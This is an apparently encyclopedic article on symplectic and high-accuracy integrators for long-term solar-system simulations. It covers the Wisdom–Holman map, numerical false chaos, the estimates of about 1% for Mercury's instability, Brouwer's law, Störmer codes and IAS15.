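Like Verlet's method, the map makes a planet's computed energy fluctuate. If a simulation starts when the energy is above its average, the planet's average energy, and therefore its period, will be slightly wrong for the rest of the run. In 1992, Prasenjit Saha and Scott Tremaine showed that this constant error in orbital speed was the map's main long-term error, and that a different starting procedure could remove it. The procedure, which they called a warmup, begins with very short steps and lengthens them gradually, so that the computed orbit adjusts slowly enough to keep the right average speed.

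The warmup makes the long-term error proportional to ε² instead of ε. In *Long-term planetary integration with individual time steps* (1994), Saha and Tremaine also gave each planet its own step size. This cut the computing time by a little more than half, which was worthwhile because solar-system simulations often ran for weeks or months.

Wisdom, Holman and Jihad Touma published a different remedy in 1996. They treated the map's positions and momenta as slightly distorted versions of the real ones and derived a formula, the symplectic corrector, to convert between them. A program applies the formula once at the start and reverses it whenever it saves results, so it adds almost no computing time. When they applied the corrector to the saved data from the 100-million-year runs, the apparent errors fell by a factor of about 1,000, which showed that most of them had come from reading the map's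 variables as if they were the real ones.

A smaller energy error does not guarantee more accurate orbits, though. *On the accuracy of symplectic integrators for secularly evolving planetary systems* (2019) tested several higher-order versions of the map on the solar system. Some reduced the energy error by a factor of 1,000 without more accurately computing the rates at which the planets' elliptical orbits slowly turn, and those rates govern the solar system's long-term evolution.

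### Speed and symplecticity

Kinoshita and Nakai, who had simulated the outer planets in 1984, turned to symplectic integrators with Haruo Yoshida to stop energy drift. In 1991, independently of Wisdom and Holman, they described the idea behind the Wisdom–Holman map, which is to split a problem into a large part with a known solution and a small disturbance.

A symplectic integrator could avoid energy drift and still be slower than a non-symplectic one. In *New Methods for Long-Time Numerical Integration of Planetary Orbits* (1992), Kinoshita and Nakai simulated the outer planets for 500,000 years with a 50-day step, using both a sixth-order symplectic integrator made of ordinary kicks and drifts and a 13th-order Störmer method. The symplectic integrator showed no energy drift, while the Störmer method's energy error grew steadily. But the symplectic run took about five times as long, because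 it needed seven force calculations per step instead of one. Kinoshita and Nakai considered energy drift the most serious problem in long simulations and thought that fast, cheap workstations had made computing time a minor one.

Wisdom emphasised speed. The 1992 account calls the difference in computing time between the map and the Orrery "the most astounding feature" of the results. It also explains that the 1982 map was symplectic, but nobody described it that way because the term "symplectic integration" had not yet been invented. In 2018 Wisdom said that "being symplectic was never the motivating property". The 1991 paper had "symplectic" in its title, so Wisdom and Holman knew about the connection by then, but the method had come from averaging.

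Wisdom also disagreed with Yoshida about why such methods work. Yoshida had written in 1993 that they conserve a shadow Hamiltonian exactly, and had used a pendulum as an example. Wisdom replied that an exactly conserved quantity would confine the pendulum's position and momentum to a fixed curve, but the simplest symplectic integrator turns the pendulum into the standard map, a textbook example of chaos. Numerical analysts would agree that conservation is only approximate. In Wisdom's description, the map exactly follows a Hamiltonian that includes the periodic kicks. That Hamiltonian changes with time, so its energy need not be conserved, and resonances between the kicks and the planets' motion can cause chaos.

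Later users mention both advantages. *Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations* (1997) attributes the popularity of symplectic methods to the conservation laws they enforce. Rauch and Hamilton, who wrote the simulation program HNBody, credit efficiency as well as long-term stability. The comparison with the Störmer method suggests that the splitting was decisive for most astronomers. Without it, good energy behaviour would have required several times as much computation, whereas the map provided it with about a tenth of the usual amount. Rauch and Hamilton also note that the work of turning an algorithm into a reliable program can keep people from using it. Free packages such as SWIFT and Mercury removed that obstacle in the 1990s.

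Many of these packages call the method "mixed variable symplectic", or MVS, because some early descriptions switched between orbital elements and ordinary coordinates. Wisdom objects to the name, since the 1991 map used Gauss's functions to avoid switching.

### Close encounters

The map assumes that the planets pull only weakly on one another. This assumption fails when two bodies pass close together, and a program that applies kicks a year apart could miss much of the encounter. When asked about close encounters at a conference, Wisdom said that the original program would also stop working if a planet's path around the Sun briefly became a hyperbola, but that this could presumably be fixed.

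Shortening the step during an encounter can bring energy drift back, as the oscillator with alternating step sizes showed. Two programs of the late 1990s avoid this in different ways. SyMBA, by Martin Duncan, Harold Levison and Man Hoi Lee, divides the attraction between two bodies into layers by distance and applies the close-range layers with shorter and shorter steps, much as multiple-time-step methods do for proteins. John Chambers's Mercury gradually transfers the attraction from the kicks to the Kepler part as two bodies approach, which changes how the Hamiltonian is divided but not the total. The enlarged Kepler part no longer has an exact solution, so Mercury integrates it with a conventional method until the bodies have separated.

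Both programs also had to give up Jacobi coordinates, which depend on listing the planets in order from the Sun and become awkward when orbits cross. They instead measure positions from the Sun and momenta relative to the whole system's centre of mass. These coordinates treat all planets alike, but they make the Sun's own motion a third part of the Hamiltonian, so the map is no longer exact even for a single planet. *A study of symplectic integrators for planetary system problems* (Hernandez and Dehnen, 2016) analyses this drawback. In its tests on the outer planets, the original map in Jacobi coordinates compared well with later variants.

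The problem is worse when a distant companion star moves the central star a great deal. *A Coordinate System for Dynamical Instabilities in Hierarchical Systems in REBOUND* (2026) reports that maps in Jacobi coordinates handle such systems surprisingly well, while maps in the newer coordinates do poorly. The paper also adds coordinates designed for binary stars to TRACE, a recent hybrid program.

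### Current use

TRACE is part of REBOUND, a free package that many researchers now use to simulate planetary systems. REBOUND's version of the Wisdom–Holman map is called WHFast. The package also offers Mercurius, a hybrid similar to Mercury, for close encounters. According to *Dynamical Instability of Multi-planet Systems and Free-floating Planets* (2025), Mercurius uses WHFast while the planets are far apart and switches to IAS15, a very accurate non-symplectic integrator, when two of them come within several Hill radii of each other. A planet's Hill radius is roughly the distance within which its gravity outweighs the star's influence. Jupiter's is about a third of an astronomical unit. *The ejection velocities of interstellar objects signpost their progenitor system architectures* (2025) used Mercurius to simulate 2,500 crowded planetary systems for 10 million years each, most of which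 were expected to become unstable and eject objects into interstellar space.

Simulations now take far less computing time than the Toolkit runs did. Richard Zeebe's program *orbitN* (2023), also built around the map, can simulate the planets, Pluto and ten asteroids for 100 million years in about 16 hours on a desktop computer. Some researchers use the extra speed to follow planets for far more orbits. *Orbital stability of compact three-planet systems III. The role of three-body resonances* (2026) followed systems for up to 10 billion orbits of the innermost planet, or about 200 billion steps, using both Mercury's version of the map and WHFast.

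Astronomers also tend to use shorter steps than Wisdom and Holman did in 1991. Hernandez and Dehnen consider a step of about 5% of the shortest orbital period small enough if there are no close encounters. That is about 20 steps per orbit, compared with 12 in the billion-year run. A step set as a fixed fraction of the period may be too long for elongated orbits, because a planet moves fastest near its star. *Eccentricities and inclinations are decoupled in super-Earth systems* (2026) therefore sets the step to a twentieth of the time scale of the planet's closest passage, and also applies high-order symplectic correctors.

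The exact ratio between the step and the orbital period can also matter. *Orbital Stability of Closely-Spaced Four-planet Systems* (2026) uses a step equal to the innermost planet's period divided by 20.618…, an irrational number based on the golden ratio. This choice is meant to reduce the chance of a resonance between the steps and the orbits, a source of false chaos that Wisdom and Holman analysed in *Symplectic Maps for the n-Body Problem: Stability Analysis* (1992).

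## False chaos in symplectic integrations of Mercury's orbit

The Wisdom–Holman map applies the planets' pull on one another as one kick per step. Real planets pull continuously, so the frequency of the kicks is an artifact, and it can resonate with the planets' motion. A simulation may then become chaotic even though the system it represents is regular. This numerical chaos is hard to recognise in the solar system, which is chaotic anyway, and energy checks may miss it. Researchers have studied it most closely for Mercury because they want to know how likely its orbit is to become unstable in the Sun's remaining lifetime.

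### Resonances between kicks and orbits

The pull between two planets depends on the angle between them, which changes at the difference between their mean motions, n₁ − n₂. The map's kicks repeat at the frequency 2π/h, where h is the time step. Wisdom and Holman found in 1992 that the map's main artifacts are resonances between the two. These occur where

k·(n₁ − n₂) = j·2π/h

for whole numbers j and k. If j = 1, exactly k kicks fit between one alignment of the planets and the next. The kicks then catch the planets at the same k angles every time, and errors that would otherwise average out add up. Jupiter and Saturn line up every 19.9 years, so a one-year step is close to the resonance with k = 20. For planets that far apart, a resonance with such a large k is very weak, which is one reason the billion-year run could use so long a step.

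A single step-size resonance makes the orbit wobble slightly but leaves it regular, because within a narrow band of orbital periods the resonant angle swings back and forth like a pendulum. Stronger resonances have wider bands. If the step is long enough for neighbouring bands to overlap, a planet can wander from one to the next, and its motion becomes chaotic. Wisdom and Holman showed that they could predict the map's main instability from this overlap. They also warned that a step-size resonance could overlap with a real resonance in the system and create false chaos there.

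### Elongated orbits

Rauch and Holman (1998), in *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator*, found that very elongated orbits are especially vulnerable to false chaos. They tested the integrator on a body that orbits a fixed centre while a weak, constant force pulls it in one direction. The exact motion is regular and has a known formula, so any chaos must come from the integrator. The force slowly changes the shape of the ellipse and, in two dimensions, periodically narrows it to a straight line.

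In one run, the orbit started with an eccentricity of 0.9 and the map took 1,000 steps per orbit. At first the energy error stayed within fixed bounds, as it should with a symplectic method. Once the ellipse became so narrow that the steps skipped over the closest approach to the centre, the energy began a random walk. The simulated body eventually escaped to infinity, which the real body would never do.

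This was surprising, because the map follows an undisturbed ellipse exactly, and the outside force matters least near the centre, where gravity is strongest. But a body on an elongated orbit passes the centre very quickly, so its motion contains rapid variations that can resonate with the slower kicks. Rauch and Holman estimate that the map is least stable at about 3/(1 − e²)^(3/2) steps per orbit, where e is the eccentricity, and soon becomes stable as the number of steps increases. The formula gives about 36 steps for e = 0.9 and about 1,070 for e = 0.99.

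Some runs with long steps were stable by luck. If the step was a simple fraction of the orbital period, one kick per orbit could settle near the closest approach, and the energy errors cancelled. Some of these runs lasted about a billion orbits without getting worse. However, weakening the outside force could make a run less stable by taking it out of the stable range.

Seppo Mikkola's version of the map takes equal steps in a variable that advances by dt/r, where r is the distance from the centre, so its time steps shorten near the centre. It treats time and energy as an extra pair of coordinates, which keeps the method symplectic despite the varying time step. In Rauch and Holman's test it remained regular with fewer than 10 steps per orbit. However, it can't handle close encounters, and none of the large studies of Mercury uses it.

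### Mercury's 1% chance of instability

Mercury's eccentricity is about 0.2, the largest of the eight planets'. Its ellipse turns slowly around the Sun, and so does Jupiter's. If the two rates of turning come close enough, Jupiter can stretch Mercury's orbit until it reaches that of Venus. Mercury may then collide with Venus or fall into the Sun. General relativity makes this less likely because it makes Mercury's ellipse turn faster, which keeps the two rates apart.

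Since the solar system is chaotic, a single simulation can't show whether this will happen. Researchers instead run an ensemble of many simulations with very slightly different starting positions and count how many become unstable. In *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008), Laskar did this with averaged equations and estimated a probability of around 1% over five billion years. The averaged equations do not contain the planets' orbital periods, so the program could take steps of 200 years or more, and the step size could not resonate with a planet's motion around the Sun. That makes the estimate a useful check on the map, although averaging also introduces errors.

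Later ensembles simulated the planets' motion directly. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations with a step of 9.13 days, which they shortened when Mercury's eccentricity passed 0.4. Their integrator, a higher-order relative of the Wisdom–Holman map, divides each step into smaller ones, so the effective step was about 5.3 days. Zeebe (2015), in *Highly stable evolution of Earth’s future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, ran 1,600 simulations with a step of 4 days, which he cut to 1 day when Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.55 or earlier, and to a quarter of a day at 0.70. Abbot, Webber and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics*, ran 1,008 with a fixed step of 8.06 days. Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, added two ensembles of 2,750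 simulations each.

| Ensemble | Simulations | Time step (days) | Unstable within 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskar and Gastineau, 2009 | 2,501 | 9.13, shorter at high eccentricity | 0.80% ± 0.18% |
| Zeebe, 2015 | 1,600 | 4, falling to 0.25 | 0.63% ± 0.20% |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2021 | 1,008 | 8.06 | 1.19% ± 0.34% |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, fixed step | 2,750 | 3.16 | about 1% |
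| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, shrinking step | 2,750 | shrinks as eccentricity rises | about 1% |

The uncertainties are one standard error. Smaller ensembles give very little information about an event this rare. In 2020, Garett Brown and Hanno Rein saw no instabilities in 96 simulations, but if the true rate were 1%, a set of that size would show none more than a third of the time.

The standard estimate of the chance that Mercury's orbit will become unstable is still about 1%, and *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) repeats it. This estimate assumes no passing stars. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (2025) cites earlier work in which stars that passed close enough to change Neptune's orbit by about 0.1% made Mercury ten times as likely to become unstable.

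### A step limit that depends on eccentricity

Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden (2021), in *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem*, argued that numerical chaos had affected all three of the ensembles that then existed, though to different degrees. They used a rule that Wisdom had proposed in 2015, which limits the step to 1/16 of the planet's effective period at its closest approach to the Sun. That period is

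τ = 2π·√[a³(1 − e)³ / (GM(1 + e))],

where a is half the length of the ellipse's long axis, G is the gravitational constant and M is essentially the Sun's mass. It is the time a full circuit would take if the planet kept the angular speed it has at its closest approach. Mercury's actual period is 88 days, so its longest allowed step is

h = (88 days / 16)·√[(1 − e)³ / (1 + e)].

At an eccentricity of 0.4, the square root is 0.39 and the limit is 2.2 days. At 0.85, roughly where Mercury has close encounters with Venus, the square root is 0.043 and the limit is 0.23 days. Even at 0.2, near Mercury's present eccentricity, the limit is 3.6 days. None of the three ensembles strictly met the limit. Zeebe's came closest, while the 2021 ensemble's step was more than twice the limit from the start.

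To test the rule, Hernandez and colleagues took one of Zeebe's simulations from the point where Mercury's eccentricity had reached 0.84 and continued it for 1,000 years with many different step sizes. With short steps, the average energy error came mostly from round-off. The error rose once the step exceeded about 1/16 of the effective period, and this rise disappeared when they removed Mercury. A higher-order integrator broke down at about the same step size as a second-order one.

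It is harder to tell whether this affected the ensembles. As Hernandez and colleagues expected, the 2021 ensemble had the most instabilities and Zeebe's had the fewest. They also found that the distributions of Mercury's eccentricity in those two ensembles mostly differed before 3.5 billion years and mostly agreed afterwards, whereas the instability rates differed significantly only after 3.5 billion years. If the longer step had produced extra instabilities by spreading out Mercury's eccentricities, the two differences should have appeared together. The ensembles also differed in other ways, such as whether they included Pluto and how they represented relativity.

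Good energy conservation does not show that a simulated orbit has the correct eccentricity, because the energy of a planet's ellipse depends on its size and not on its eccentricity. In an example from *orbitN*, a simplified treatment of relativity, also used in the 2021 and 2022 ensembles, conserved its own version of the energy well. But Earth's eccentricity departed from the result of a more accurate treatment after about 37 million years, whereas two programs that both used the more accurate treatment agreed for about 44 million. Another method followed the accurate orbits more closely than the simplified treatment did, even though its energy error grew steadily.

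### Fixed and shrinking steps compared

The two 2022 ensembles tested the rule more directly. In one, the program halved the step whenever it was about to exceed the 1/16 limit. Each halving changes the shadow Hamiltonian, but only about four halvings take a run's step from 3.6 days to 0.23. In the other, the step stayed at 3.16 days. That exceeds the limit once Mercury's eccentricity passes about 0.25, and it is more than 13 times too long at an eccentricity of 0.85.

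The two ensembles had statistically indistinguishable numbers of instabilities, and both agreed with the results of Laskar and Gastineau and of Zeebe. But at some point between 3.75 and 4.75 billion years, the 2021 ensemble had significantly more instabilities than every other ensemble except the one with the shrinking step.

Abbot and colleagues had earlier suggested that the 2021 rate might be higher because they counted any approach within 0.01 astronomical units of Venus as an instability, while the older studies followed Mercury until it collided with something. But the 2022 ensembles used the same definition, planets and treatment of relativity. The remaining explanations for the difference from the fixed-step ensemble are the longer step, a more elaborate version of the map, and chance. Chance is plausible because the 2021 ensemble had only 12 unstable runs, and a comparison repeated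 at many dates will sometimes cross the 5% significance threshold by chance.

The 2021 step was exactly √65 days. Abbot and colleagues chose an irrational number to avoid step-size resonances, but those resonances depend on the ratio of the step to the planets' periods. A day has no connection with Mercury's orbit, so an irrational number of days is no safer than a whole number.

The four ensembles other than the 2021 one contain 9,601 simulations in total. In these, the probability of instability rises nearly ninefold every two billion years, from about 0.03% after two billion years to about 0.9% after five billion.

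*Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015), another paper by Zeebe, reports that the choice of coordinates also strongly affected the statistics for Mercury. The coordinates that SyMBA and similar programs use for close encounters make instabilities too rare. As far as their published descriptions show, the five ensembles in the table do not have this particular problem.

### How long can the step be?

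Abbot and colleagues also looked for the longest step that worked. They added 1,000 massless copies of Mercury to the solar system, spread around its orbit, and counted how many kept their eccentricity below 0.8 for a million years. All of them did at steps of up to 9.1 days. In a second test, they removed Mercury and placed the copies at various distances from the Sun. At 0.4 astronomical units, close to Mercury's real distance, the limit was 8.8 days.

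These limits are about four times the 2.2 days that the 1/16 rule allows at an eccentricity of 0.4, and nearly 40 times the 0.23 days it allows at 0.85. According to Abbot and colleagues, much of the gap arises because an ensemble does not have to follow Mercury's last orbits accurately. Most simulations in which Mercury's eccentricity exceeds 0.4 for a significant time eventually become unstable, so errors made after that point have less effect on the count. That would make 2.2 days a more relevant limit than 0.23 days, and the 2.2-day limit is not far below the 3.16 days that worked.

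One possible reason for the remaining gap between 2.2 and 9 days is that the tests covered only a million years. Abbot and colleagues extended some runs of the first test to 10 million years and found similar results. Tests of this length would detect numerical chaos that quickly overwhelms an orbit, but they could miss a slow, false spreading of eccentricities over billions of years. The 2021 ensemble's step of 8.06 days would have passed both tests.

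Rein, Brown and Kanda (2025), in *On the statistical convergence of N-body simulations of the Solar System*, addressed this by simulating the full five billion years. They found that steps of up to 32 days gave physical results for both the instability rate and the rates at which the planets' orbits slowly turn. A 32-day step is about a third of Mercury's period and nine times the 1/16 limit at its present eccentricity. If this holds, a step of 8.06 days was short enough, and chance is the most likely explanation for the extra instabilities reported in 2021.

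The result conflicts with the 1/16 rule only if the rule applies to every quantity. Instability seems to depend mainly on how the orbits slowly turn and change shape, and a simulation may get this right while badly misplacing Mercury along its orbit. Laskar's averaged equations support this because they leave out motion along the orbit and still give about 1%. A long step can still distort other quantities. In *Mean-element Parareal* (Hippke, 2026), a 24-day step gave an error of about 80% in the computed sensitivity of the planets' orbital sizes to small changes.

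Researchers who need accurate individual orbits therefore still use short steps. Zeebe's standard orbitN runs, which help geologists date rocks using past changes in Earth's orbit, use a 2-day step. *Milanković Forcing in Deep Time* (2024), which simulated 64 versions of the solar system over 3.5 billion years, used a 4-day step by default because this is close to the 1/16 limit for Mercury's present orbit.

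Short steps also take less computing time than they used to. Hippke's program simulates five billion years with a 6-day step in 5.8 hours on one processor core, or 52 minutes on 64 cores. At the single-core speed, 10,000 such simulations would take about 58,000 core-hours, which a university computing centre could provide. Running 10,000 simulations with an 8-day step and another 10,000 with a 2-day step should show whether the 2021 excess was real.

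### Selecting simulations that head for instability

Instabilities in the next two or three billion years are too rare for ordinary ensembles to measure well. Laskar and Gastineau saw two in the first three billion years, and Zeebe saw one. In 2021, Abbot and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that concentrates the computing time on simulations that seem to be heading for instability:

1. Start 1,008 simulations and give each a weight of 1/1,008.
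2. During the last billion years before a target date, pause every 200 million years. Rank the simulations by how much the smallest distance between the orbits of Mercury and Venus has varied over the previous 400 million years.
3. Preferentially copy simulations that have moved up the ranking and stop those that have moved down, keeping the total number of active simulations constant. Adjust the weights to compensate, and shift Mercury by about a centimetre at random in each copy so that the copies separate.
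4. Add up the weights of the simulations that become unstable. The sum is the estimated probability.

In the simplest case, splitting a simulation with a weight of 1/1,008 into four copies gives each copy a weight of 1/4,032, so an instability in one copy counts a quarter as much as one in the original. Laskar in 1994, and Konstantin Batygin and Gregory Laughlin in 2008, had used a cruder method, copying only the simulation that had gone furthest and discarding the rest. This could show that an instability was possible, but not how probable it was.

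The algorithm estimated the probability of instability over the next two billion years at about 1 in 10,000, using as little as a hundredth of the computation that ordinary simulations would need. The two methods agreed within their uncertainties at 3.0 and 3.2 billion years, where ordinary simulations also had some instabilities. Both sets of simulations used the same 8.06-day step, so this agreement supports the algorithm but not the accuracy of the integrator.

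Selection of this kind could in principle favour numerical artifacts. The ranking picks out simulations in which Mercury's orbit varies a great deal, and these are more likely to reach the high eccentricities at which a fixed step is least reliable. The weights ensure that copying does not inflate the estimated probability on average, but they cannot distinguish a false instability from a real one. Suppose the integrator wrongly destabilised one simulation in 20,000. Such errors would make up half of an estimate of 1 in 10,000, yet an ordinary ensemble of 1,008 simulations would have only about a 5% chance of containing even one. (An optimizer that simply keeps its highest-scoring candidates does not have the protection of weights at all.)

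Abbot and colleagues acknowledged that their integrator might be inaccurate at high eccentricities, and suggested switching to Zeebe's more computationally demanding scheme there. They expected details such as the time step to matter little for target dates of 2.4 to 3.2 billion years, but thought such details could matter a great deal for dates less than a billion years away.

Nothing so far suggests that artifacts inflated the result. The four pooled ensembles, most of which used shorter steps, imply a probability of about 1 in 3,000 over two billion years, which is higher than the algorithm's estimate. But the evidence is weak, because one of the algorithm's three trials had only one instability in the first two billion years. A better test would be to take the simulations that the algorithm copied most often and restart them from an earlier date with a much shorter step. Chaos would change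 the individual paths, but the proportion that became unstable should stay about the same.

Machine learning may also improve the ranking. *AI can identify Solar System instability billions of years in advance* (Abbot, 2024) describes a classifier trained on the 2022 ensembles. It was about as accurate as the earlier measure in the last two billion years before an instability, and it remained useful up to 3.5 billion years ahead. If the training data contain numerical artifacts, a classifier can learn to recognise them as easily as real warning signs. The close agreement between the results from fixed and shrinking time steps suggests that such artifacts were rare in this training data.

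## High-accuracy alternatives to symplectic integration

Shortening the step is one way to avoid false chaos. Some researchers went much further and made the error in each step smaller than the last digit the computer stores. An integrator that accurate doesn't need a symplectic formula, because each step matches the exact motion as closely as the stored numbers allow, and the exact motion is symplectic. Only round-off error remains, and how fast it grows over billions of steps depends on whether it is random.

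### Brouwer's law

In 1937 the astronomer Dirk Brouwer worked out how random round-off error accumulates. Grazier, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Brouwer's Law*, give a simplified derivation. Suppose rounding changes a body's velocity at each step by a random amount of typical size σ, as likely upwards as downwards. The changes partly cancel, so after n steps the velocity is typically wrong by σ√n. Each change also displaces the body by an amount that keeps growing. A change made k steps ago has moved it by about k·h·σ, where h is the time step, and combining all these displacements gives a typical position error of about

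hσ·√(n³/3).

Brouwer's law states that random round-off makes the error in a planet's energy grow as the square root of time, and the error in its position along its orbit as time to the power 3/2. If the rounding favours one direction, the energy error grows in proportion to time and the position error as time squared. After ten billion steps, the total energy error is about 100,000 times the error from a single step if the rounding is random, and ten billion times if it is biased.

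*A wider state, not wider arithmetic, for single-precision time integration* (Barad, 2026) uses a running total to show how easily bias arises. In single precision, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.05 to a million 10,000 times gives 1,000,625 instead of 1,000,500, because the computer rounds up every time. Adding 0.03 never changes the total. An integrator has the same problem when it adds a small displacement to a large coordinate, and shorter steps make the displacements smaller and more numerous. In Barad's simulations of airflow over a wing, the lift computed in single precision was 2.1% too high at first, then 4.5% and 7.7% too high as Barad refined the grid and halved the time step.

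Compensated summation is the standard remedy for rounding error in long orbital simulations. The program uses a second variable to store the part of each addition that rounding would discard, and includes it in the next addition.

### Störmer codes with negligible truncation error

Grazier, Newman and their colleagues used a 13th-order Störmer method, a close relative of the Digital Orrery's predictor, but took about 1,000 steps per orbit, compared with the Orrery's 110 to 130 for Jupiter. *Achieving Brouwer's law with high-order Störmer multistep methods* (Grazier, Newman and colleagues, 2005) shows that, at that step size, the truncation error in one step is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.5, which is below the double-precision rounding level of about 10⁻¹⁶. For an orbit as nearly circular as Jupiter's, the same formula gives about 10⁻²⁹.

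The group also had to keep the round-off error random. The usual form of a high-order Störmer formula multiplies past accelerations by large coefficients of alternating sign, so large terms nearly cancel and digits of precision are lost. They rewrote the formula in terms of successive differences between accelerations, which makes all the coefficients positive and steadily smaller. They also added the terms from smallest to largest and used the leapfrog form instead of the two-step form. Rewriting the coefficients could save four or more digits, and ordering the sum saved another two or more.

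In tests on a single planet, the position error after 100,000 orbits fell steeply as the step h shrank to about a thousandth of the orbital period. Below that, the error rose again, roughly in proportion to 1/√h, because more steps meant more rounding error. In runs of ten million orbits with an eccentricity of 0.05, the energy error grew as time to the power 0.52 and the position error as time to the power 1.54. The final energy error was about 10⁻¹¹, as expected for a random walk of ten billion steps.

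By comparison, with Verlet's method at the same 1,000 steps per orbit, the computed position of a planet on a circular orbit is off by a full lap after about 76,000 orbits. For Jupiter, that is less than a million years.

### Is the outer solar system chaotic?

In *Long simulations of the Solar System* (2004), Grazier, Newman and colleagues then used the code to simulate the four giant planets forwards for about 400 million years and back again, from 16 sets of starting conditions. The typical error in a planet's direction from the Sun was at most 1.1 degrees, and it grew no faster than Brouwer's law allows. In a chaotic system, round-off error would have grown exponentially in both directions. They concluded that the outer solar system is not chaotic and that earlier reports of chaos were questionable. They argued that the chaos disappears once the steps are short enough and the round-off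 is under control.

Some evidence supported this. According to Hayes, Newman and others had shown in 2000 that one set of starting conditions looked chaotic with the Wisdom–Holman map at a 400-day step, but regular once the step was below about 50 to 100 days. Sussman and Wisdom had found chaos among the giant planets in 1992, but the measured divergence time changed with the step size, which suggested a numerical cause.

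However, the chaos also had a physical explanation. Murray and Holman's 1999 paper, *The Origin of Chaos in the Outer Solar System*, traced it to a resonance among three planets. Jupiter makes five orbits in nearly the time that Saturn makes two, which slightly varies the shape of Jupiter's orbit. Jupiter also makes nearly seven orbits for each one of Uranus. Together, these effects produce a cluster of very weak resonances, each covering about three parts in a million of the size of Uranus's orbit. Neighbouring resonances overlap slightly, which makes the motion chaotic. The theory predicted which orbits for Uranus would be chaotic, and simulations largely agreed. In 2024, *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* still relied on a marginal overlap of this kind in its application to the outer planets.

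Murray and Holman measured a divergence time of about 7 million years. They also moved Uranus by up to 1,500 kilometres, about twice the uncertainty in its orbit, and found chaos every time. They considered the solar system "almost certainly chaotic". (The chaos is harmless for now, since they estimated that Uranus would survive for about 10¹⁸ years.)

Wayne Hayes resolved most of the dispute by rerunning the simulations from both groups' starting conditions. *Surfing on the Edge* (Hayes, 2007) reports that Murray and Holman's conditions produced a chaotic solar system and the Grazier group's produced a regular one, even with very accurate integrators. When Hayes brought the two sets of conditions to the same date, they agreed to a few parts in ten million, about as precisely as astronomers know the planets' positions. The groups had simulated slightly different solar systems, both consistent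 with observation, and neither had made an obvious mistake.

Hayes then took 31 sets of starting conditions from a standard table of planetary positions, rounded each to seven digits, and paired each with a copy in which Uranus was moved by 1.5 millimetres. Over 200 million years, 21 of the 31 pairs separated exponentially. *Is the Outer Solar System Chaotic?* (Hayes, 2008) reports that fewer than 10% still looked regular by a billion years. In one case, changing the size of Uranus's orbit by about 300 kilometres was enough to switch between chaos and regular motion. Three integrators gave consistent answers: the Wisdom–Holman map with steps of 8 days or less, a Störmer code from Newman's group, and a 27th-order method using 19-digit arithmetic.

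Longer steps gave unreliable answers for individual cases, but they did not make chaos more common. The number of chaotic cases stayed between 17 and 21 for every step size from 2 to 400 days, with no clear trend. Hayes suggested that a long step accurately simulates a slightly different solar system, which may fall on the other side of the boundary between chaotic and regular motion. A better starting procedure or better symplectic correctors could test this idea, but Hayes did not try them.

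All 16 of the Grazier group's runs were regular, perhaps because they were not independent. If two-thirds of plausible starting conditions are chaotic, the odds against 16 independent runs all being regular are many millions to one. But a table of planetary positions describes one computed history of the solar system, so starting conditions taken from it at different dates, without heavy rounding, lie on almost the same orbit. Hayes rounded to seven digits, which would have scattered the starting conditions across the range that observations allow.

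### What the extra accuracy costs

Rauch and Hamilton disagreed that such accuracy required a Störmer code. Their program HNBody adds compensated summation to the Wisdom–Holman map. This addition reduced round-off error by several orders of magnitude and lengthened runs by less than 10%. HNBody reproduced one of the best Störmer calculations of Earth's past eccentricity almost exactly. Rauch and Hamilton concluded that the map was about ten times more efficient than Störmer methods, even when round-off limited the accuracy. But their paper is an unfinished draft and gives no run times to support the tenfold figure.

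Hayes measured a much smaller advantage for the map. Simulating the giant planets for 200 million years took 26 hours with the map at an 8-day step and 40 hours with the Störmer code at a 4-day step, but the map was slower when both used the same step size.

The two results may differ because Rauch and Hamilton included the inner planets. A Störmer code that takes 1,000 steps per orbit needs a step of about 4 days for Jupiter but about 2 hours for Mercury. HNBody used steps of 1.5 to 4 days for all the planets. The map's advantage should therefore be large for the whole solar system but modest for the giant planets alone.

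### IAS15

Störmer codes need a fixed step and smooth orbits, so they are poorly suited to close encounters. Rein and Spiegel (2014), in *IAS15*, developed a 15th-order integrator that chooses its own step. It builds on a method that Edgar Everhart published in 1985, and each step works as follows:

1. Approximate each body's acceleration during the step by a seventh-degree polynomial, using the previous step to guess the coefficients.
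2. Calculate the positions and forces at seven chosen moments within the step.
3. Correct the polynomial and repeat until it stops changing, which usually takes two rounds.
4. Compare the polynomial's last term with the acceleration itself. If their ratio is b, the right step length is the current one multiplied by (10⁻⁹/b)^(1/7). If the current step was too long, discard it and try again.

Rein and Spiegel aimed for a truncation error of about 10⁻²⁸ per step in IAS15. This is far below round-off, but truncation error is systematic, so it could add up to 10⁻¹⁶ over the 10¹² steps in a run of ten billion orbits at 100 steps each. IAS15 uses compensated summation to keep round-off small, and its varying step helps to keep round-off random. A varying step would spoil the shadow Hamiltonian that a symplectic method relies on, but IAS15 doesn't need one.

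Rein and Spiegel used their integrator to simulate the outer planets for a billion orbits of Jupiter, about 12 billion years, from 20 slightly different starts. The energy error grew as the square root of time throughout. The symplectic map in the Mercury package did worse. With a 1-day step, its energy error began to grow in proportion to time after 1,000 orbits, and with a 0.1-day step it grew more than 100 times faster. Symplectic integration limits truncation error but does not prevent biased round-off error. Rein and Spiegel attributed the growth to Mercury's code rather than to the symplectic method, and HNBody's results suggest that careful programming can remove much of it.

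IAS15 takes a tenth as many steps as the Grazier group's code but needs about 15 force calculations per step, so it calculates forces about 1,500 times per orbit, compared with 1,000 for the group's code. In a short test on the outer planets, IAS15 was faster than the map with symplectic correctors only when the required energy error was below about 10⁻⁸. The map takes less computing time for large ensembles that can tolerate bigger errors.

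Astronomers choose IAS15 when the map's assumptions fail, for example when bodies pass close together, when orbits are extremely elongated, or when no single body dominates. It also handles non-conservative forces such as the drag of sunlight on dust. In Rein and Spiegel's test on 100 comets crossing Jupiter's orbit, IAS15 conserved the relevant energy-like quantity to about one part in 10¹⁴.

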